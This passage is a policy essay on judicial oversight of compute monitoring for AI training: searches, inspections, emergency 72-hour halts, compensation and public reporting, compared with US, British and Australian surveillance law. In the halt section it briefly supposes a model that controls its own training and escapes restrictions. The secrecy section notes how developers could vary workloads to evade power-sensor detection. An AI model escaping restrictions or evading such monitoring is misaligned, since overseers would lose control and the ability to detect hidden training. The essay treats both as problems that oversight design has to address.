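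The Fourth Amendment offers uncertain protection once the government lawfully holds the data. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for information about an American. Because that case concerned private messages, it would probably do little to help a company keep its chip totals from a tax inspector. Limits on searching compute records would have to come from the statute.

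A compute law could list the permitted uses of monitoring records, such as finding undeclared training runs and checking that reports are accurate. Any official who wanted to search the records for another purpose would need an individual order based on facts about the customer. An official who came across evidence of smuggling during permitted work could pass it on but would have to tell the judge. The list has to be short, because a long one would limit searches as little as the lists of purposes in British bulk warrants do.

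Investigators would lose less than they might claim, because a prosecutor who suspects a customer of fraud could still take a subpoena or a warrant to the cloud company that holds the original records. Officers already take warrants to AI companies. Pfefferkorn (2026) discussed these warrants in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a lecture that followed up an earlier article about a warrant to OpenAI. The restriction would stop officials from using the regulator's database to bypass those procedures.

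Searches for a pattern are difficult to handle because the official doesn't yet know whose records will match. For example, an official might ask for every customer that rented more than 5,000 chips and paid through a company less than a year old. Police run similar searches with geofence warrants, which require a technology company to search all its users' location data for people who were near a crime. The Supreme Court heard its first case on these warrants in April 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026).

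A compute law could split a pattern search into two stages. A judge would first approve the pattern and see how many customers matched it. The regulator would get their names only if the number was small enough and the pattern was clearly connected to a suspected violation. If 300 of the 4,000 customers matched, the judge could tell the regulator to narrow the search before it learned any names.

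### Individual orders for inspections and stops

American law allows an inspection to begin with suspicion of one site or with a plan to check a fair sample of sites. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses entry. They can get one by showing evidence of a violation or that they chose the business under a neutral plan. A compute regulator could use the second method for random checks. If 20 of the 30 inspections in the example came from a lottery, the judge would confirm that the regulator had drawn those sites at random and had not picked companies it disliked.

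Congress could try to avoid warrants by treating AI data centers as a closely regulated industry, but by 2015 the Supreme Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. *Johnson v. Smith* shows why a legislature shouldn't count on adding a fifth. In 2024 a federal appeals court revived a challenge by a Kansas dog trainer and his wife to a state law that let inspectors enter their homestead without a warrant.

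Even in a closely regulated industry, the government can inspect without a warrant only if it has a substantial interest, a real need to do without the warrant, and an adequate substitute for it, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The court also revived the couple's claim that Kansas could not make a license depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights. A compute law that granted training licenses only to companies that agreed to inspections might face the same challenge.

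A judge should be careful with sensor alarms when an inspection rests on suspicion. The method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested caught at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose the regulator ran one check with those error rates on each of the 4,000 customers, and 2 of them were secretly training. It would expect about 2 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged customers would be breaking the rules. An alarm would therefore be much too weak as evidence to justify entering a building. If the regulator then ran a second, equally accurate check whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, a customer flagged by both would have about an 80 percent chance of being in violation.

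The calculation depends on how common hidden training is, which nobody knows. But it shows that a judge should ask for the false-alarm rate, the number of customers checked, and at least one independent fact about this customer.

A less intrusive check may also make the inspection unnecessary. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that classifies workloads by type, which could give regulators a minimally invasive way to detect training. The judge could ask whether the regulator has tried such a check before sending in inspectors.

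Inspectors may also see the work of customers they have no reason to suspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centers separately from others so that close monitoring reveals less about unrelated users. For existing buildings, an order could name the rooms or racks that inspectors may examine.

Automated alarms also create a legal problem. Lu writes that in cases about child abuse images, two federal appeals courts held that the government needed a warrant to open files that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others disagreed. If a provider's software flagged a customer's training run, an official who opened the customer's files might be breaking the law in some parts of the country but not others, unless the official got an order first.

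The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies doesn't fit either form of approval perfectly. The evaluators would need constant access, so a judge couldn't issue an order for every file they opened. The judge could instead approve the terms of the arrangement once a year and require a separate order before evaluators read users' conversations or took copies of model weights out of the building.

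The case for individual approval is strongest for stop orders, because they burden one company heavily and depend entirely on facts about its model. The July version of FRONTIER would have placed the review after the order was issued. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expire after 90 days, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing within the executive branch, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

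An earlier draft of the same legislation would have used the courts more directly. If an independent verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have taken the matter to a judge, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. This approach involves someone outside the executive branch earlier, and it suits an unreleased model because there is time to argue.

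Other proposals would give stop powers to more officials. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. California's governor has released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). If several of these proposals became law, a developer could receive conflicting orders from two federal departments and a state. Sending all the orders through one court would at least let the same judge see them together.

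With two stop orders a year, a judge would have time to hear both sides. The developer would know about the order anyway, so there would be less need to hear only from the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found that the First Amendment may protect model algorithms or outputs to some degree without preventing regulation. A regulator that had already persuaded a judge could better defend its order against First Amendment claims. The main argument for acting without a judge is that a dangerous run may need to be stopped before a judge can rule, but a separate emergency procedure can cover those cases.

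### Objections to judges approving compute monitoring

Judges know little about chips, and this is a weakness in certifications, where a judge has to understand how providers measure utilization or what a sensor records. The mixed design limits the problem because there are only two certifications a year, so the court could hire an engineer to examine each one and a lawyer to argue against it. Applications to search or inspect mostly raise questions that judges handle all the time, such as whether the evidence supports the suspicion and whether the search is broader than necessary. Judges would need help with error rates, but a single short guide by a statistician would cover most cases.

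Companies may worry more that the approval process will expose their secrets. With every application, court staff and outside lawyers get another chance to read about a training run, and a rival could learn from a leak when a new model is coming. Removing the company's name from a ruling might not help much, because only 15 developers are above the threshold, and the run's size could identify which one it was.

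The court could keep applications sealed and delay publication until the developer releases or abandons the model. It could also limit what the regulator includes in an application, since a judge can decide whether a report has a suspicious gap without seeing the model's design. The mixed design again has an advantage, because the court would have 234 files to protect instead of more than 8,000.

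BIS already decides tens of thousands of export license applications a year, one at a time. This shows that an agency can handle individual decisions in large numbers when each application contains facts about a particular buyer and use. But licensing doesn't replace independent approval of monitoring. In licensing, a company asks for permission and supplies the facts, and BIS judges the company's plans. Nobody outside the executive branch judges what BIS does with the information afterwards.

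Having a judge approve every export license as well would make little sense, because it would slow trade and judges have no special skill in deciding whether a foreign buyer might pass chips to an army. The risk in licensing is that BIS treats similar companies differently, which a judge reading one application at a time would probably miss. A reviewer who compared a random sample of decided cases would be much more likely to find it.

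## Urgent approval when there is no time to ask first

Requiring a judge to approve every inspection and stop order works only if the regulator has time to ask. In emergencies, surveillance laws let an official start first and seek approval within days. The American, British and Australian exceptions differ less in their deadlines than in what happens if the judge refuses.

### Who can act first

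In the United States, the Attorney General can start emergency surveillance of one target after finding that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would support one. The Justice Department must tell a judge of the surveillance court at once and apply for an order within seven days. According to the statute's text on CustomsMobile, the surveillance must end when the agency has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the order, or after seven days without an order, whichever comes first. The same limits apply to emergency physical searches, according to CustomsMobile, and these searches are the closest American parallel to entering a data center before asking for approval.

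Section 702 had a looser exception. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could together start collection under a new certification if waiting might mean losing important intelligence. They had seven days to send the certification to the court, which then had its usual 30 days to rule. A program with thousands of targets could therefore run for more than five weeks before a judge ruled on it.

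In urgent cases, a British minister, or a chief constable for police hacking, can issue a warrant before a Judicial Commissioner has approved it. If a minister has expressly approved the warrant but can't sign it in time, a senior official can sign it instead. A Judicial Commissioner must then rule on the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued.

Australia lets a senior law enforcement officer authorize a surveillance device or access to a computer when it isn't practicable to apply for a warrant. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25*, the grounds are an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial property damage, an urgent search for a child under a court recovery order, or a risk of losing evidence of certain serious crimes. The officer must apply to a judge or tribunal member for approval within 48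 hours. Two federal agencies can also disrupt data on a computer in an emergency, but only when there is such a risk of violence or property damage.

| Power | Deadline | The operation after a refusal | The information after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency order | Apply within 7 days | Ends at once | Officials can't use it in any official proceeding |
| Section 702 exception, until June 2026 | Submit within 7 days | The government fixes the fault within 30 days or stops | Officials can't use information about Americans in proceedings unless the court allows it after a fix |
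| British urgent warrant | Judge rules by the third working day | Stops as soon as reasonably practicable | The judge may order destruction or set conditions |
| Australian emergency authorization | Apply within 48 hours | The judge may end it, or issue a warrant for the future | The judge can control its handling but can't order destruction |

### How often officials claim an emergency

Britain publishes the most useful figures on urgent approval. According to IPCO, 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (about 9 percent) and 565 of 3,028 hacking warrants (about 19 percent) were urgent in 2024. Nine interception and hacking warrants were refused that year. Even if all nine were urgent, commissioners approved about 99 percent of the urgent ones. IPCO's table of refusals doesn't separate urgent cases, although IPCO asked for the number of urgent refusals on the form it used to collect statistics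 for 2023.

IPCO reported that ministers approved 341 urgent warrants in 2017, before judges began reviewing such warrants. Ministers approved them in cases such as a threat to someone's life within 24 hours or the imminent arrival of a large drug shipment.

In Australia, the federal police made the only emergency authorization for a surveillance device in the year to June 2025. No agency had made one the year before, and no agency used the emergency powers over computer data in either year.

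ODNI's list of American statistics for 2025 does not include a count of emergency approvals. The best-known figure dates from 2003, when Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate he had signed more than 170 emergency orders since the September 11 attacks, over three times the total for the previous 23 years.

The clearest American example of misusing urgency involved requests that no judge reviewed. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" asking for customers' records immediately. Many of the letters promised that a subpoena would follow. The Justice Department's inspector general found that many of the requests did not concern emergencies, and that the FBI often obtained the records without having asked prosecutors for the promised subpoenas.

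The known British failures look more like mistakes. IPCO's 2018 report describes an urgent warrant that officials never sent to a judge. It was active for five working days, and the Home Office noticed the omission only when the agency tried to renew the warrant. The minister and a commissioner then approved a new application for the same activity. IPCO was confident that changes at the Home Office would prevent a repeat. In November 2021 the department found another error in its arrangements for warrants authorized out of hours, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament.

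Police have also exaggerated urgency to get communications data faster, but an official outside the force still checked those requests first. The police approve the most urgent requests themselves, so falsely claiming that level of urgency would avoid the outside check.

### Why the consequence of refusal matters more than the deadline

The deadlines are hard to compare. Australia's 48 hours is the time an officer has to apply, while Britain's limit is the time a judge has to rule. Britain counts only working days, so a judge may have until the end of Wednesday to consider a warrant issued on Friday morning. Governments also change their deadlines. OpenJurist's *50 USC 1843* contains an older American rule on emergency collection of call records that allowed 48 hours, while the newer text in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* allows seven days. Britain appears to have temporarily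 extended its limit to nine working days during the pandemic, a change still visible in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*.

An official can copy a developer's files in an afternoon. A judge who refuses approval afterward cannot prevent the copying, even if the deadline for review is two days rather than seven, but can still affect whether the agency benefits from it. If the agency may keep and use the files after a refusal, it has little reason to wait for approval, however short the deadline.

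The American rule removes much of that gain automatically. After a refusal, the government can't use the information, or evidence derived from it, before a court, a regulator or a legislative committee. The ban also applies if the agency stops the surveillance before the judge rules and never gets an order. Outside official proceedings, officials need an American's consent to use what they learned about that person, unless the Attorney General decides that it shows a threat of death or serious injury. The agency may still use information about foreigners as intelligence.

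In Britain, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the commissioner order the information destroyed or limit its use, but doesn't require either. Whatever the agency did before the refusal stays lawful, as does anything it could not reasonably stop in time. The commissioner must consider arguments from the agency and the official who issued the warrant, but the target has no right to be heard. The minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider an order to destroy information.

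This flexibility is useful because a judge who knows that a refusal will make vital information unusable may approve a weak request to save it. A British commissioner can instead find the urgent warrant unjustified and still let police use one message to find a kidnapped child. The American exception for threats to life addresses the same problem more narrowly.

Australia takes a third position on destruction. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* (2004) lets a judge decide how officers must handle the information but doesn't let the judge order them to destroy it. This preserves evidence for anyone investigating the officers, but sensitive material remains even after a judge has found that the emergency was not justified.

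A compute law could resolve this conflict by requiring the regulator, after a refusal, to hand every copy of the material to the court under seal. The overseer could use the sealed material to investigate what officials did, and the court would destroy it when the investigation ended. Officials would still remember what they had read, so the law should also keep them off any later case against the same company unless a judge agrees.

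### Which compute emergencies can't wait

Most inspections can wait for a judge. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization. The chips together perform about 10^24 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 96 days. If a duty judge takes a full day to decide whether inspectors may enter, the developer completes only about 1 percent of the run in that time.

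Waiting for approval is more dangerous when someone is stealing a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A useful emergency order would block the transfer and let any training continue, since stopping the chips would not stop the copying.

A run that is about to finish is a harder case. In the example, a regulator that discovered the run on day 93 would have three days left, too few for a slow court to act. But by then the developer would have saved versions of the model that might be nearly as capable as the finished one. Halting the run would accomplish little unless the order also stopped the developer from copying or using those versions.

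An order to keep all copies of a model on their present machines harms an honest developer much less than a halt, and may be enough until a judge rules. Before stopping a run, the regulator should have to explain why such an order would not work. A halt would be justified if, for example, the model was controlling its own training and had already escaped other restrictions.

Halting a run costs the developer money, which deleting data afterward can't restore. Renting the compute for 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at 2024 prices, or a little more than $1 million a day over 96 days. If the chips stood idle, a three-day halt would waste about $3 million of compute. A 90-day order, the length in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would waste about $94 million, almost the price of the whole run. The developer might reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but it could also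 lose customers to a competitor that finished first.

A halt therefore needs stronger evidence than an inspection. In the earlier example of 4,000 customers, halting runs after a single sensor alarm would stop about 20 innocent customers for every guilty one.

### A 72-hour halt

An emergency halt could work as follows. The time limits are a proposal, but most of the steps resemble existing law.

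| Time | What the law would require | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The head of the regulator signs the order, states the facts, and tells the duty judge and the overseer | The US Attorney General must tell a judge when starting emergency surveillance |
| As soon as the order arrives | The developer saves the model and its logs, then pauses the run | US law lets the government require a provider to preserve records while it seeks a court order |
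| Within 24 hours | The regulator applies to the court and gives the developer its evidence, except what the judge agrees to withhold | Australia's 48 hours and America's seven days to apply |
| After 72 hours | The run may resume unless the judge has extended the halt after hearing the developer | US emergency surveillance ends after seven days without an order |
| Within seven days | The regulator sends the overseer a full report, including the developer's estimate of its losses | Australian agencies must report data disruption to an ombudsman within seven days |
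| After the ruling | The government pays for the halt if the run broke no rule | British law on suspected unsafe products |

Letting a regulator stop a business before a judge rules has a precedent outside surveillance. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of that part of the mine, and the operator can challenge the order afterward. Mine inspectors can usually see the danger, though, while a compute regulator may have to infer it from power readings and incomplete reports. That is a good reason to let only the head of the compute regulator issue such orders.

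The 72 hours should include nights and weekends, because the developer loses money then too. The judge could hear both sides by video on the second day. If the judge needed longer, the developer could offer to keep the model on its current machines in return for permission to resume the run.

Saving the model matters to both sides. Developers already save their work regularly in case a chip fails, so they should lose little progress in an orderly pause. An expert can also use the saved model and logs to check later whether the regulator was right. A developer that deleted them would destroy the evidence that could clear it, so the law could deny it compensation.

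British product safety law offers a useful model for compensation. Since 1987, it has let officials suspend the sale of suspect goods for up to six months. They must compensate the owner if the goods broke no safety rule and the suspension wasn't due to the owner's neglect or default. The owner doesn't have to prove that the officials acted unreasonably. A compute law should copy this, because a careful regulator will sometimes have good reasons to halt a run that turns out to be harmless, and the developer shouldn't have to pay for protecting everyone else.

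The payment could cover idle chips and the cost of restarting. Lost profits would be much harder to calculate, since nobody can know how a delayed model would have sold, and claims could reach billions of dollars. Excluding lost profits would undercompensate some developers, which is another reason to keep the halt short. The money should come from general government funds, because officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous run if the payment came out of the regulator's own budget.

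Notice to the overseer should go out automatically when the official signs the order. Otherwise a forgotten case could stay hidden, like the British warrant that nobody sent to a judge. The overseer should also receive reports on halts that the regulator lifts before the court rules. An official could otherwise stop a company's run for two days, withdraw the order and never have to defend it. A second emergency halt of the same run should require new facts.

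The judge should also have a middle option between approving the halt and ending all scrutiny. An Australian judge who finds that an emergency authorization was unjustified can still issue a warrant if surveillance has since become necessary. Similarly, a judge could let a training run resume but send inspectors to the data center the next morning.

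## Public statistics and published rulings as a check on secret monitoring

The judge who rules on an emergency halt and the overseer who later reads the file both work in secret, so everyone else has to rely on what the government and the companies publish. American law requires the government to publish yearly statistics and important court rulings, and it lets companies publish rough counts of the demands they receive. The public has learned a good deal about surveillance from these disclosures. But in 2026 senators and privacy groups accused the government of missing the legal deadline to release the ruling that allows Section 702 surveillance to continue.

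### What the American statistics count

ODNI published its first yearly statistics in June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress has since made many of the figures mandatory. The thirteenth report, from April 2026, covers court orders and their targets, searches for information about Americans, and criminal cases in which prosecutors gave notice that they would use evidence from surveillance. It also covers national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval.

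The number of Section 702 targets, which rose by a fifth in 2025, is an estimate. Many other figures are counts, but agencies don't all count the same way, and they sometimes correct old numbers after an audit or a new legal decision about what to include.

A published count can mislead if it comes without an explanation. When the NSA reports on a foreigner's messages, it usually hides the name of any American person or company involved, but other agencies can ask for the name. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests, nearly double the 12,873 of the year before. ODNI explained that the increase came from a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, readers could mistake the increase for growing curiosity about Americans. ODNI also warned that it often can't explain a change without revealing sensitive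 information.

ODNI doesn't publish how many Americans have had messages collected because they wrote to a Section 702 target. Dan Coats, then ODNI's director, told the Senate in 2017 that a reliable estimate was not feasible. ODNI also doesn't publish how many companies have received directives. The public can see that the program is growing, but not how much of Americans' correspondence it collects.

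### The duty to publish significant rulings

Statistics don't show how judges interpret the law. In 2015, after the dispute over the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to review each surveillance court decision containing a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable. The director can black out passages. The director can also withhold a whole ruling to protect national security, but must then publish the Attorney General's summary of the legal interpretation. A 2024 amendment added a 180-day deadline.

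The system for publishing rulings worked in 2025. ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of that year's Section 702 ruling on September 12, 178 days after the court issued it. In July, the government had cleared for release a January opinion of the FISC (2025), probably the one refusing to approve an FBI surveillance technique.

Outsiders have little power to enforce the duty to publish rulings. According to EFF, a digital rights group, a federal court in California held that it could not rely on the 2015 law in a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The court let the government withhold six opinions in full. ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group, asked the surveillance court itself to release significant opinions from before the 2015 law. That court said it had no jurisdiction over the request, and the Court of Review said it had none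 over the appeal.

The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2021. Theodore Olson, solicitor general under President George W. Bush, said publication of the surveillance court's rulings "should not be up to the executive branch alone" (The Washington Times, 2021). A judge on that court can propose publishing a ruling, but the executive branch decides what to black out.

### What companies may publish

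American companies generally can't say exactly how many national security demands they have received, but the 2015 law lets them publish ranges. A company that reports national security letters separately from surveillance orders must use bands of 500 or 1,000. It must also wait 540 days before counting the first surveillance order for a new service, so that users don't learn that the government has just gained access. If it reports only a combined total, it can use bands of 250 twice a year, or bands of 100 once a year for a period that ended at least a year earlier.

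The lowest reporting range always starts at zero, so a company that received no demands can look the same as one that received 99. Twitter sued in 2014 to publish exact figures, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against it. The government had argued that exact figures would help adversaries work out which services it was watching and which were safe to use.

In Australia, a technology company may publish the exact number of assistance notices it has received over any period of at least six months. Police figures are also detailed, but the public version of ASIO's annual report leaves out many comparable figures.

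Britain differs mainly in who writes the report. ODNI coordinates the agencies whose surveillance it describes, whereas the Investigatory Powers Commissioner writes the British report and can include refusals, serious errors and criticism. The Prime Minister must publish the report. After consulting the commissioner, the Prime Minister can remove passages, for instance on national security grounds, but must tell Parliament that material has been removed.

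### A figure that changed British law

Britain also offers a clear case of a published figure leading to reform. In February 2015, the commissioner who then inspected police access to communications data reported that 19 police forces had made 608 requests for such data over three years to find journalists' sources. The commissioner recommended that a judge approve these requests. The following month, the government changed the official code to require police to get a judge's approval, and the Investigatory Powers Act later gave the job of approving them to the Judicial Commissioners.

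A newspaper campaign also contributed to this change. It had begun the previous autumn, when newspapers learned that police had secretly obtained a political editor's phone records. But the government's draft code that December asked police only to give special consideration to requests for journalists' records. After the commissioner showed that the practice was widespread, the government agreed to require a judge's approval.

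The American evidence is harder to interpret. The government published the ruling on the FBI's search for political donors in May 2023, and Congress tightened the rules for such searches eleven months later. But the intelligence committees had been entitled to see the ruling long before the public did, and the FBI had already changed many of its own rules.

### The March 2026 ruling

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court issued a ruling in which it reportedly objected to search filters. Congress was then deciding whether to renew Section 702, so the timing of the ruling's publication mattered a great deal.

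At the end of April, Senator Ron Wyden got the intelligence committee's leaders to commit to pressing for the ruling's release within 15 days. The House then passed a 45-day extension of the law by 261 to 111, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The commitment did not bind the administration. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, the committee's chair, had objected to a version of the extension that would have required the release.

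The administration let the May 15 date pass. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told other senators that the ruling described "serious abuses" and directed them to a classified letter in the Senate's security office. Senators could therefore learn what the court had found but couldn't debate it in public or tell voters how it had affected their decision.

September 13 was 180 days after the ruling. Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised lawmakers that he would meet the legal deadline (Starks, 2026, *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*). On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, to demand the ruling's release. The office of Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither of Clayton's two predecessors that year had responded to the committee leaders' request and that Warner expected Clayton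 to publish the ruling.

The government may have a technical defense. The 2024 amendment seems to count the 180 days from the start of the declassification review, and officials might claim they started the review late. That would be a poor excuse, since they met the earlier date the year before. There is also no public sign that they have used the law's alternative of withholding the ruling and publishing a summary.

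EPIC requested the ruling on October 7. ODNI agreed a week later to handle the request quickly but then left two reminders unanswered, and EPIC sued for the ruling on November 24. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ruling was still secret on November 28. EPIC has a good chance of making ODNI answer, because the Freedom of Information Act sets its own deadlines. Getting the full text will be harder, because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material.

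A late release may be of little use. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on November 20 that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. If they succeed, the program will be renewed before most legislators' constituents have seen the court's latest findings on it.

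A similar dispute arose in the spring over FBI records of earlier breaches. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that had sued for the records, said the Bureau finished reviewing them on March 23 but then held them for more than two weeks. Cato has a stake in the lawsuit, but it published a date from the records that supports its account.

### The security case for secrecy

Surveillance works best when targets don't know which of their communications an agency can read. FPRI's *Why So Secret?* (2018), an essay from a foreign policy think tank, defended the surveillance court's secrecy by citing the "unique fragility" of communications intelligence. A target who learns that an agency can read one messaging service can switch to another in minutes, and the agency may need years to regain access. Harmless-looking details can also reveal a method when an adversary combines them.

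The argument for secrecy applies to parts of compute monitoring. If a regulator published exactly how its power sensors had caught a hidden training run, another developer could vary the work per training step to avoid detection. A published list of sites due for inspection would help smugglers.

However, an agency can usually explain a legal dispute without revealing the method. The main question in the March ruling seems to be whether using a filter counts as a search, and PCLOB had already described one such filter in a public report. The court may have been considering more sensitive tools, which would justify redacting how they work. Hiding the court's answer to the legal question would be much harder to justify, because analysts' duties toward Americans depend on it.

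Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that or a real security concern is the reason for it. The officials who decide how much of a ruling to release often work for the agencies criticized in it. A judge or overseer who has read the whole file can better check their reasons for withholding material.

### When only 15 companies are covered

A compute regulator would have fewer secret methods to protect than an intelligence agency, but it would have more trouble hiding companies' identities. ODNI can publish a total of nearly 350,000 targets without exposing any of them. If a regulator covers only a dozen or so frontier developers, publishing even a single count can reveal which company it refers to.

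Suppose the regulator in the earlier invented example of 15 developers announces that it stopped two runs this year. If 13 developers truthfully tell their investors that none of their runs were stopped, anyone can narrow the stopped runs down to the other two developers. A quarterly announcement would be worse, because rivals could match it to a recently delayed model launch.

American-style reporting bands would hide too much. A developer that received two demands would report 0 to 99, just like one that received none, so the public could not tell them apart. Bands of five would be more informative, but a count reported as 0 to 4 would still hide whether the regulator had used its power to stop runs at all.

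Totals of computing power have a different problem, which is that they can let one developer estimate another's use. Suppose 15 developers report a total of 5 × 10^27 operations. The largest used 3 × 10^27, the second-largest used 1.5 × 10^27, and the others used the rest. The second-largest can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the largest used at most 3.5 × 10^27, which is within 17 percent of the actual figure. For the same reason, statistical agencies often withhold a total when one firm dominates it or when fewer than three firms contribute.

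Withholding one number may not keep it secret. If the regulator reports that judges considered 30 inspection requests and that 27 concerned cloud customers, readers can work out that the other three concerned developers.

A yearly report could avoid these problems by using the following headings. The figures are invented, but the first four match the workload in the earlier example.

| Heading | True figure | What to publish |
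|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 8,030 | The exact number, without the total computing power |
| Requests to search stored records | 200 | The exact number and the purposes |
| Requests to inspect | 30, including 3 at developers | The total only |
| Requests to stop a run | 2 | "0 to 4" at first, and the exact number a year later |
| Judges' decisions, except on stop orders | 203 approved as proposed, 18 changed, 6 refused, 5 withdrawn | The exact numbers |
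| Reasons for refusals | 6 | A short explanation of each, without company details |
| Compliance incidents | 9 | The exact number, what happened, and how long the regulator took to report each one |
| Records given to other agencies | 12 | The exact number and the agencies' names |
| Rulings not yet published | 1 | The date, the general subject and the deadline for release |
| Corrections to earlier reports | 2 | The old and new figures |

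The published count of judges' decisions has to exclude stop orders. Otherwise, a reader could take the 234 requests that the court in this example handles each year, subtract the 200 searches, 30 inspections and two yearly certifications, and work out that there were two stop orders, which the regulator was trying to hide.

Publishing the exact number of stop orders late would do the public little harm, because the number is useful mainly for showing over time how the regulator uses its power. The delay would also give a stopped developer time to release or abandon its model. A developer should still be free to announce an order against itself, because much of the secret information belongs to it. A publicly traded company may have to tell its shareholders anyway, as Nvidia did when the government restricted its H20 chip.

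Compliance incidents need much less protection because they are the regulator's own mistakes. If an official looked up one developer's plans without permission, the report can describe the misuse without naming the developer, and the overseer can tell the developer privately. If reports left these incidents out, the regulator could use companies' confidentiality to hide its own conduct.

The refusals need some editing before publication. It is safe to publish that a judge refused an inspection because the regulator relied on one sensor alarm, and officials would learn what evidence to bring next time. Adding that the suspected run used 80,000 chips might identify the developer.

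The overseer should write the statistical report, as in Britain. Rulings also need a publication process that doesn't stall when officials fail to act. The judge could write a public version alongside the sealed one, and the court could release the public version automatically after 90 days unless the judge publicly grants an extension. American courts would hesitate to publish classified material over the president's objection, but most of what a compute regulator holds would be trade secrets, which judges already seal and unseal in ordinary lawsuits.
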